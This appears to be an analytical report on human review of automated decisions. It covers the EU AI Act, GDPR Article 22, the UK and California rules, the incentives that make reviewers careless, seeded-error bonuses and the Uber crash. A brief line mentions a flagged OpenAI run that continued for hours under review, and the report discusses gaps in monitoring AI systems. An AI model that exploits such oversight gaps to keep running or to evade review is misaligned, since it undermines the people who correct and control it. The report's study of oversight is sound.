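Most laws don't require organisations to test their reviewers with seeded errors. The European Union's AI Act lists what reviewers must be able to do, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. Data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so a company can try to avoid the restriction by hiring a reviewer, even one who does very little.

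### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and parts of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III lists pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not claims, so the invented insurer could argue that its claims software is not high-risk. It should get legal advice first, because IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* mentions software that routes insurance claims alongside software that ranks job applicants.

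Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Safeguards can be built into the system or carried out by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must also enable reviewers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Research and past incidents suggest how each could fall short.

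| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Only 6 of 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment reported noticing that their AI was getting worse |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors |
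| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanations often make people accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Polish employment advisers could override their algorithm, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar | A flagged run at OpenAI continued for two and a half hours after a person began to look at it |

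Points (a) and (c) correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to what they call causal power. Point (b) is the weakest because it requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias but not to reduce that bias, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough to comply. None of the five points covers whether the reviewer has the time or any reason to intervene.

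In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. This is slightly unfair, because Article 14 only requires the system to make these tasks possible. But a provider can meet that requirement even if nobody manages to do the tasks, and the errors still get through.

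### Two people for a face match

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Either person can therefore block a match. Suppose each would catch half of the false matches and wrongly reject 2% of the true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would let through 25% of the false matches, compared with 50% for one person alone, and reject about 4% of the true ones. The extra wrong rejections are worth accepting if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

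The improvement will be smaller if both people look at the same two photographs, knowing that the software has matched them. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Law enforcement, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology, do not need the second person if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

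### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

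The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but no court has had the chance to rule on this. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, companies point to an organisation chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly.

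The logs may be more useful than the chart. If they record how long each review took, a regulator could find reviews that were too quick to have been genuine.

### Sixteen months' delay

These duties were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

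The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official standards, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one standard, on quality management. The others are still in development, and until they are finished, providers have no official standard to follow for Article 14.

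The delay also creates a lasting gap, because systems that reach the EU market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private company that buys its software early and doesn't substantially modify it could avoid the duties for years. For now, nobody can measure whether Articles 14 and 26 improve how people review AI-assisted decisions.

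### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the best-known rule on automated decisions. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour.

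A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Automated decisions that use health data require explicit consent or a substantial public interest, so a health insurer has fewer grounds for automating decisions than a shop that offers credit.

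The legal requirement depends on what counts as a "solely" automated decision. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement had to be more than "a token review". On that reading, a decision is still solely automated if the reviewer approves every score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to justify a decision it had not made.

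The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign at the end, but it doesn't quantify "strongly". The invented insurer's original reviewers accept about 97% of the AI's recommendations. That could mean they rely on it heavily, or just that it is right 98% of the time. A court would need to know their detection rate to tell which.

In February 2025 the Court also made it easier for people to contest a decision. It ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that these are trade secrets, it must submit that claim to a court or the responsible authority rather than refuse to explain.

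### Uber's fine

Regulators do enforce Article 22, at least in clear cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced an €825 million fine against Uber for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained and that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. Uber has appealed.

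*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review during that period. If Uber had employed someone to approve each deactivation in a second or two, the drivers would have been no better off, but the authority would have had to prove that the review was meaningless. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, though it is less clear that it gives them a reason to let that person do the job properly.

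### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and made the quality of human review part of the statutory test. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

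The Act also relaxes the rule by letting companies automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or weaker.

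Britain's intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision doesn't count as entirely automated if a reviewer has that opportunity but never uses it, so nominal control satisfies the law.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has examined how employers apply the ordinary test when they use software to screen job applicants. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to invite. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, on the evidence, employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

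The ICO's case study shows how this happens. The software rates candidates green, amber or red, and the manager has been trained to review everyone. Because there are so many applications, the manager reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates to have received a solely automated decision, even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore contain both real and nominal control, and the candidates who lose out get the nominal kind. The ICO also says that experts' work on the software's design does not count as human involvement, because they finished it long before any of the candidates applied.

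This is a demanding test. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Seven years later, most of the employers the ICO examined had still misjudged their own systems. The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

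Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, thinks the law needs to go further. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo reports that it would also require prior approval for high-risk systems. Crick quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

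Meeting that standard would change how most reviewers work. The most obvious way to comply would be to have them judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, though this did not help in the heart-sound experiment. The government had two months to reply but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

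### California's three conditions

California has written a more concrete definition. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare.

A person's involvement takes a system outside the rules only if that person:

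- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The condition about other information is the most useful. A reviewer who sees only the AI's recommendation and its reasons has probably not met this condition, however long they spend reading. Cigna's doctors would have had trouble meeting it too if they saw little beyond the codes and policy that the software had already compared. But the rules don't require reviewers to be good at finding errors.

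Businesses that use the technology must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. In some cases, they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

### The cheapest way out of the rule

If the law regulates only fully automated decisions, the cheapest way to avoid it is a token reviewer, who signs each decision without examining it. Ljungholm (2026), a legal scholar in Bucharest, argues that the threshold in Article 22 of the GDPR "dissolves the moment a deployer hires" someone. As a statement of the law this is too strong, since regulators have said for years that a token review doesn't count. As a description of the incentive it is about right. The invented insurer's choices look like this:

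| Arrangement for 100,000 claims | Cost of review | Wrong decisions | Is a person meaningfully involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | $0 | 2,000 | No |
| A reviewer signs each claim in 1.2 seconds | $1,300 | 2,000 | No, but every record has a name on it |
| A reviewer spends six minutes on every claim | $400,000 | 2,960 | Yes |
| A reviewer spends six minutes on each of the 10,000 most doubtful claims | $40,000 | 1,576 | Only for those 10,000 |

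Using a token reviewer saves $398,700 compared with reviewing every claim properly. The law removes this saving only if a regulator is likely to check whether the signed-off claims were properly reviewed and can prove it when they were not.

The arrangement in the table with the fewest wrong decisions leaves 90,000 claims to the AI alone, and any significant refusals among them would be solely automated. Giving every claim six minutes of review solves this legal problem but results in 2,960 wrong decisions instead of 1,576. As a compromise, the insurer could let the AI pay claims automatically and have a person decide every refusal, since few people would object to an automatic payment. But if most refusals are correct, reviewers will again have many chances to overturn correct decisions.

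Britain's new rule weakens the incentive to use a token reviewer by making automated decisions legal. A lender can now openly let software decide and offer a human review to anyone who contests the result. But these safeguards cost money, so firms are still tempted to use a token reviewer instead. The safeguards also protect only people who use them, and many who are wrongly refused never appeal. The change helps health insurers less because their medical data are still under the tighter restrictions.

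The AI Act is harder to escape this way, because adding a reviewer does not usually stop a system from counting as high-risk. But the Act makes an exception for systems that only prepare for a person's assessment or do some other limited task, provided they do not profile people. A provider could therefore benefit from describing its software as preparatory.

How organisations label their systems affects what regulators know about them. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO takes the low figure to mean that many systems keep a person involved. Yet its own inquiry into recruitment found that most employers who said this about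 their systems were wrong, so the true figure is probably higher. The ICO also cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more basic criticism in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement.

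Green argues that all of these policies rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. People defer to wrong advice, override correct advice and struggle to judge how good an algorithm is. The policies also give false reassurance, which lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer every objection by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

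He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose 2023 article Crick summarises, list several other roles, such as taking responsibility, justifying a decision and slowing a process down. *Better together* (2025), an article on the AI Act by Ana Maria Corrêa and colleagues, likewise identifies the claim that assigning oversight to named people creates accountability. The reply is a fair criticism of any test that only counts errors. But accountability without control produces the moral crumple zone, so reviewers still need enough power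 and information to be fairly held responsible.

Another reply is that institutions matter more than individuals. Johann Laux argued in 2024 that oversight depends on the competence, information and incentives that an organisation gives its reviewers. The evidence partly supports this. Staff at the American child-welfare hotline, who had heard the caller's account, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Sweden's radiologists found more cancers while doing less reading. Green's claim is therefore too pessimistic if it means that oversight never works, but his proposal doesn't depend on that. If some arrangements work and others fail, regulators have even more reason to check each one.

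The most serious difficulty is that an agency that can't prove its oversight works may have to give up the algorithm. People would then make the decisions alone, and they may make more mistakes than the AI, as they did in the experiment on fake hotel reviews. Schwemer and Koivisto suspect that EU law rests on an unexamined trust in human judgement, and that this trust can entrench bad practices simply because people carry them out. Green's test would be fairer if agencies had to compare each proposed arrangement with both the algorithm alone and their current practice.

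The insurer is a private company, so Green's proposal doesn't cover it, but it could meet a similar requirement by testing its reviewers with deliberately planted errors. A reviewer who signs in 1.2 seconds would catch none of them, and the insurer could no longer use the signature to avoid legal requirements.

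## Why does careful review cost more as the AI improves?

An insurer whose reviewers miss planted errors could try paying them to do better, but it would have to judge them by their decisions because it can't see how hard they looked. When the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 98% of the time, and one who catches half of the errors without adding any is right 99% of the time. When the AI is wrong on 0.2%, the two reviewers are right 99.8% and 99.9% of the time. The careful reviewer still works just as hard on each claim, but is now hard to distinguish from the one who accepts everything.

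### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, called this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 paper. If an employer pays reviewers for correct decisions, careful review earns them extra money only when the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, that happens less often, so the employer has to offer more for the same attention.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager might respond by limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, by letting the AI decide alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The manager can choose any of these even when a person and a good AI together would make the best decisions.

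Yin, Su and Li (2026) study the problem in a more general model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The reviewer chooses a level of effort *e* between 0 (submit whatever the AI produced) and 1 (catch every error). Effort is unpleasant, and each increase is more unpleasant than the last. The employer can't observe effort and can pay only according to which final outputs are correct.

In a simple version, the detection rate equals *e*, effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2 dollars per case, and the employer pays *R* dollars for each correct output. (The ordinary wage pays for the time, so this is only the extra cost of concentrating.) An output is correct unless the AI is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer's expected gain per case is:

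*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* and the reviewer's costs at the rate *e*. The reviewer therefore stops adding effort when *e* = *R* × *p*, and an employer who wants half of the errors caught must pay *R* = 0.5/*p*. The last column of the table assumes that each missed error costs the employer $10,000.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Expected pay per case | Saved per case by catching half of the errors |
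|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $500 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $5 |

At a 10% error rate, this review saves the employer far more than it costs. At 1% the employer roughly breaks even, and at 0.1% it would pay about $500 to save $5. The reviewer's effort costs only 12.5 cents in every row, and almost all of the money goes to rewards for outputs that would have been correct anyway.

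The invented insurer's AI is wrong on 2% of claims, so the insurer would have to pay reviewers $25 per correct decision to get careful review, or about $2.5 million a year for all 100,000 claims. On the 10,000 claims that the AI flags as doubtful, 12% of recommendations are wrong, so $4.17 per correct decision is enough, and the total is about $39,000. This is why the Wharton advice is to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because reviewers have more reason to look for errors when they know where errors are likely.

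### Can a cleverer bonus avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that the simple version is typical. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and reviewers care only about their average earnings, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Random spot checks don't change this, because an employer who checks one output in ten has to make the reward for each checked output ten times as large.

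Their second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which outputs are correct, including thresholds, prizes and comparisons between reviewers. The payment still grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls. For reviewers who care only about average earnings, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). This lower bound rises much more slowly than 1/*p*, since log(1/*p*) triples when *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/*p* rises a hundredfold.

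The cost grows only if the number of outputs judged together stays the same as the AI improves. Suppose the employer in the simple case pays about $82 for a batch of 100 decisions, but only if all of them are right. At a 1% error rate, this also produces *e* = 0.5, and it costs about 50 cents per case instead of $49.75. At a 0.1% error rate, paying about $820 for a batch of 1,000 on the same condition produces the same effort at the same cost per case.

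With large batches, much of the cost shifts from bonuses to checking, because the employer has to check enough decisions to include some of the AI's real errors. A full check costs the insurer $12, so finding one error costs $1,200 on average when the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and $12,000 when it is wrong in 0.1%.

### Should effort stay the same?

The theorems are about the cost of keeping review effort constant, but an employer may not want constant effort. If errors become rarer and no more harmful, the employer gains less by looking for them.

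In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a checker who accounts for the full consequences of missed errors. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with it later takes ten hours if the checker misses it. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and less than a minute when it is wrong in 1%. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking isn't worthwhile.

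Some of the decline in review is therefore sensible. The paradox matters when errors are rare but very costly. In the bottom row of the table, for example, 12.5 cents of effort would save $5, but the employer can't afford to pay for that effort by rewarding accuracy.

Both models also assume that the checker knows the AI's error rate. Lijo tested the effect of a false belief about that rate on AI reviewers checking figures in short business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers might react less strongly, but an employer that advertises its AI's accuracy to them risks letting more errors through.

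### Do people slacken when the AI is better?

In the best-known test, a 2022 field experiment described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each judge 44 job applications, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its advice more automatically and made less accurate decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

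The simple model can also produce more errors in the final output when the AI is more accurate. At $4 per correct output, a reviewer whose AI is wrong 25% of the time makes the maximum effort and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, effort falls to 0.6 of the maximum and 6% of the outputs are still wrong. But Dell'Acqua offered every group the same bonus, so the experiment shows that effort fell when pay was fixed. It doesn't show how much pay would have restored that effort.

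A larger fact-checking experiment found a smaller drop in effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true. Those who saw an AI's assessment made 9–11% less effort, measured by time, use of outside sources and clicks on a search link. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a drop of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information raised it more than the lost effort lowered it. Participants lost more accuracy by trusting their own information too much than by making less effort.

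Paying reviewers for accuracy may also fail because more effort won't help a reviewer who can't tell a good refusal from a bad one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters judging an AI's output were right 67.3% of the time without an accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus didn't help raters who had AI assistance either.

These experiments support the theory's first step, that people look less carefully when a machine can do the work. Their results differ on how much this matters, and none of them measures how the necessary payment changes as errors become very rare. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time errs far too often for the theorems to predict enormous payments.

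### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for finding errors planted in test cases, which they call sentinel tasks. In an ordinary spot check, the AI is usually right, so a reviewer can pass by approving its answer without looking, but doing the same on a sentinel task means missing the error.

If 5% of cases are seeded and each one found earns the reviewer $10, expected pay rises by 0.05 × $10, or 50 cents, per unit of effort. In the simple model, the reviewer chooses *e* = 0.5. This calculation does not include the AI's own error rate, so the result is the same at 10% and at 0.1%. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per case. Because reviewers can't tell which cases are seeded, they have to look just as hard at the real ones. Seeding therefore keeps reviewers as alert as they would be with a worse AI, without the extra wrong decisions.

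For the insurer's 10,000 flagged claims, the bonuses would come to only about $2,600 a year, but the seeds would cost about $25,000. That covers the 526 or so seeds needed to make up 5% of the reviewers' work, each taking an hour to prepare and 12 minutes to review. A cheaper version seeds 1% of cases and pays $50 for each one found. The average incentive is the same, but the insurer needs only about 100 seeds, which cost just under $5,000. Each of its four reviewers would then see about 25 seeds a year, and luck alone could easily move a bonus of around $630 up or down by $125. Reviewers who dislike that kind of risk would find the larger prize less motivating than its average value implies.

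The scheme also has a loophole, which Yin and colleagues rule out by assuming that reviewers never change a correct output into a wrong one. When the only options are to pay or refuse a claim, a reviewer could reverse every recommendation without reading anything, find every seed and collect 50 cents per case. An honest reviewer would earn half as much for more work. The insurer could close the loophole by adding an equal number of old claims that the AI decided correctly and paying $10 for each one the reviewer leaves unchanged. Reversing everything would then earn no more than accepting everything, and careful review would earn more than either. The expected bonus would rise from 25 to roughly 75 cents per case.

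Realistic seeds may also become harder to find. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct AI outputs or reusing the AI's past errors, which are harder to recognise. But as the AI improves, it makes fewer errors to reuse, and a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

So far, the support for paying reviewers this way is theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70–80%. But they simulated the human labellers using the model's formula for effort, and real labellers might not follow it. When Holstein and colleagues paid people a bonus for solving photograph tasks themselves, some submitted the AI's answer and still received the bonus.

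### Dismissal, licences and pride

Reviewers are rarely paid by the correct decision, and many work carefully anyway. The theory could be missing whatever motivates them.

Reviewers may stay careful even when errors are rare if they have something to lose. The theorems assume that payments can't be negative. If the employer in the simple case could fine a reviewer $50 for each missed error at a 1% error rate, or $500 at 0.1%, the expected fines would be 25 cents per case at either error rate. A base payment of 37.5 cents would cover the fines and the effort, however good the AI became. Few employees would accept such fines, but dismissal works similarly.

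Suppose a full-time reviewer handles 20,000 claims a year with an AI that is wrong on 0.1% of them, and the job is worth $20,000 more to the reviewer than the next best one. To deter a missed error as strongly as a $500 fine would, the threat of dismissal has to amount to a 2.5% chance of losing the job for each miss. If only 5% of missed errors are discovered, the employer would have to dismiss the reviewer half the time it discovers one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors, as the employer wants, still misses ten a year and has a 22% chance of losing the job. If the AI's error rate fell below 0.05%, even certain dismissal for every discovered miss would be too weak to replace the fine needed.

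Reviewers with a professional licence risk more than their current job, because losing the licence can end their career. But they face that risk only if someone discovers the error and reports it. Cigna's medical directors were doctors, and according to ProPublica they still signed denials in batches.

The theorems cover only pay based on whether the result was right, but licensing bodies and employers can also judge how someone worked. If a log shows that a doctor never opened the file, an employer can act on that even if the decision was right, so this incentive does not fade as the AI improves. However, it mostly ensures a minimum of effort, since a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

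According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but this depends on what motivates the reviewer. Someone who feels bad about each missed error behaves as if *R* were higher, but that motive weakens as errors become rarer, while someone who takes pride in reading every file properly gets the same satisfaction whatever the error rate.

Breast screening suggests that the second kind of motive, or something like it, can be strong. A radiologist in the Swedish trial who called every mammogram normal would have been right about 99% of the time, yet the two-radiologist procedure without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers. Radiologists also have long training and colleagues who read the same scans, and they eventually learn about the cancers they missed. An insurance reviewer who works alone and never hears how a claim turned out has fewer reasons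 to keep looking.

### When the employer gives up on careful work

An employer can also respond by redesigning the job so that it no longer requires much care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, model this choice. High effort always produces a good result, while low effort produces one with probability *q*. The employer pays only for good results and can't pay less than zero, so the lowest wage that makes high effort worthwhile is:

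wage = (cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − *q*)

The wage must be higher still if the worker could do better elsewhere. In this model, AI makes both careful and low-effort work easier, but it helps more with low-effort work because it is good at producing acceptable output. This widens the gap in effort between the two, so the wage for careful work has to rise.

Suppose a piece of work is worth $300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, low effort succeeds 80% of the time, and the worker's best alternative is worth $10.

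| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker of high effort | $30 | $25 |
| Cost to the worker of low effort | $20 | $5 |
| Wage needed for high effort | $50 | $100 |
| Employer's profit with high effort | $250 | $200 |
| Employer's profit with low effort | $210 | $225 |

Before AI, the employer pays $50 for careful work, which leaves the worker with $20 after the cost of effort. With AI, the employer's most profitable choice is to pay $15 for low effort, which leaves the worker with $10. The employer's profit also falls, from $250 to $225. Fahn and colleagues call the first arrangement a good job, because the worker exercises judgement and takes responsibility for quality. They call the second a bad job, which is narrower and more standardised, such as signing whatever is in the queue.

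An employer that loses money this way would prefer to keep the AI out, but may be unable to stop workers from quietly using a chatbot. Employers are less likely to switch to bad jobs when workers have good alternatives, because they then have to pay well to attract anyone, and it costs less to turn that pay into a reward for careful work. Seeded errors, or any other way to observe effort, would make good jobs cheaper to keep, but the model doesn't include them.

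*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar mechanism in a model of investment firms. A better machine makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so a firm that keeps the worker has to offer more performance pay. Once the machine is good enough, the firm earns more by dropping the worker and keeping the whole return, even though the investment then produces less.

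## Why do organisations fund automation before oversight?

A firm that drops its reviewers because careful work costs too much often doesn't bear the consequences of the mistakes that follow. When the hypothetical insurer wrongly refuses a claim, most of the harm falls on the patient, and little of it appears in the insurer's accounts.

### Who pays for a wrong decision?

Suppose reviewers spend six minutes on each of the insurer's 10,000 most doubtful claims. This costs $40,000 a year and reduces the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,576. Suppose each wrong decision does $500 of harm in total to the patient, who pays or goes without treatment, the doctor, who resubmits the bill, and the insurer, which handles the appeal. Preventing 424 errors is then worth $212,000 to all three, more than five times the cost. But if the insurer bears only a tenth of the harm, the review saves it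 $21,200, leaving it with a net loss of $18,800.

| Review | Cost | Errors prevented | Net gain for everyone | Net gain for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| A 1.2-second signature on every claim | $1,300 | 0 | −$1,300 | −$1,300 |
| Six minutes on each of 10,000 doubtful claims | $40,000 | 424 | $172,000 | −$18,800 |
| Twelve minutes on each, with the redesigned screen | $80,000 | 604 | $222,000 | −$49,800 |
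| Six minutes on every claim | $400,000 | −960 | −$880,000 | −$448,000 |

The twelve-minute reviews are best for everyone combined, provided they raise the detection rate to 65% without more wrong overrides. The insurer does best with no review, or with the signature if it has to show a regulator that somebody looked. Even the six-minute reviews would pay for themselves only if the insurer bore at least about 19% of the harm. Economists call the harm it doesn't bear an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it.

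The insurer's share of the loss also depends on the type of error. It loses money when it wrongly pays a claim from its own funds, but when it wrongly refuses a $350 test, it keeps the $350 unless the patient appeals, and few do. An insurer that looked only at its own accounts would therefore have reviewers check payments before refusals, although wrongful refusals probably do more harm.

Public bodies can have the same problem without a profit motive. In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of Britain's equality regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a search by HMRC, the UK tax authority, for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. The time a family spends correcting such a mistake does not come out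 of HMRC's budget.

### Visible savings, invisible harm

Even an organisation that wanted to count everyone's losses would have trouble finding them. Cigna could estimate that adding one test to its PxDx list would save $2.4 million a year. But someone would have had to read patients' files to estimate how many of the resulting refusals would be wrong, and the process was meant to avoid that work.

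The insurer's manager sees that the reviewers cost $40,000 and changed 776 recommendations, but can't tell from those figures that 600 of the changes were right and 176 were wrong. When a reviewer correctly reverses a refusal, the accounts show only a cost, because the insurer pays another claim. A manager who needs to cut costs can see exactly how much dismissing the reviewers would save, but would need a separate study to find out how it would affect patients.

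### Two operators, then one

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed the crash.

The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber relied on the operator to act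 instead, but the system did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about one second before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

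Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had fitted a tablet that made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator still gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. A second operator might also have objected to the first watching a television show.

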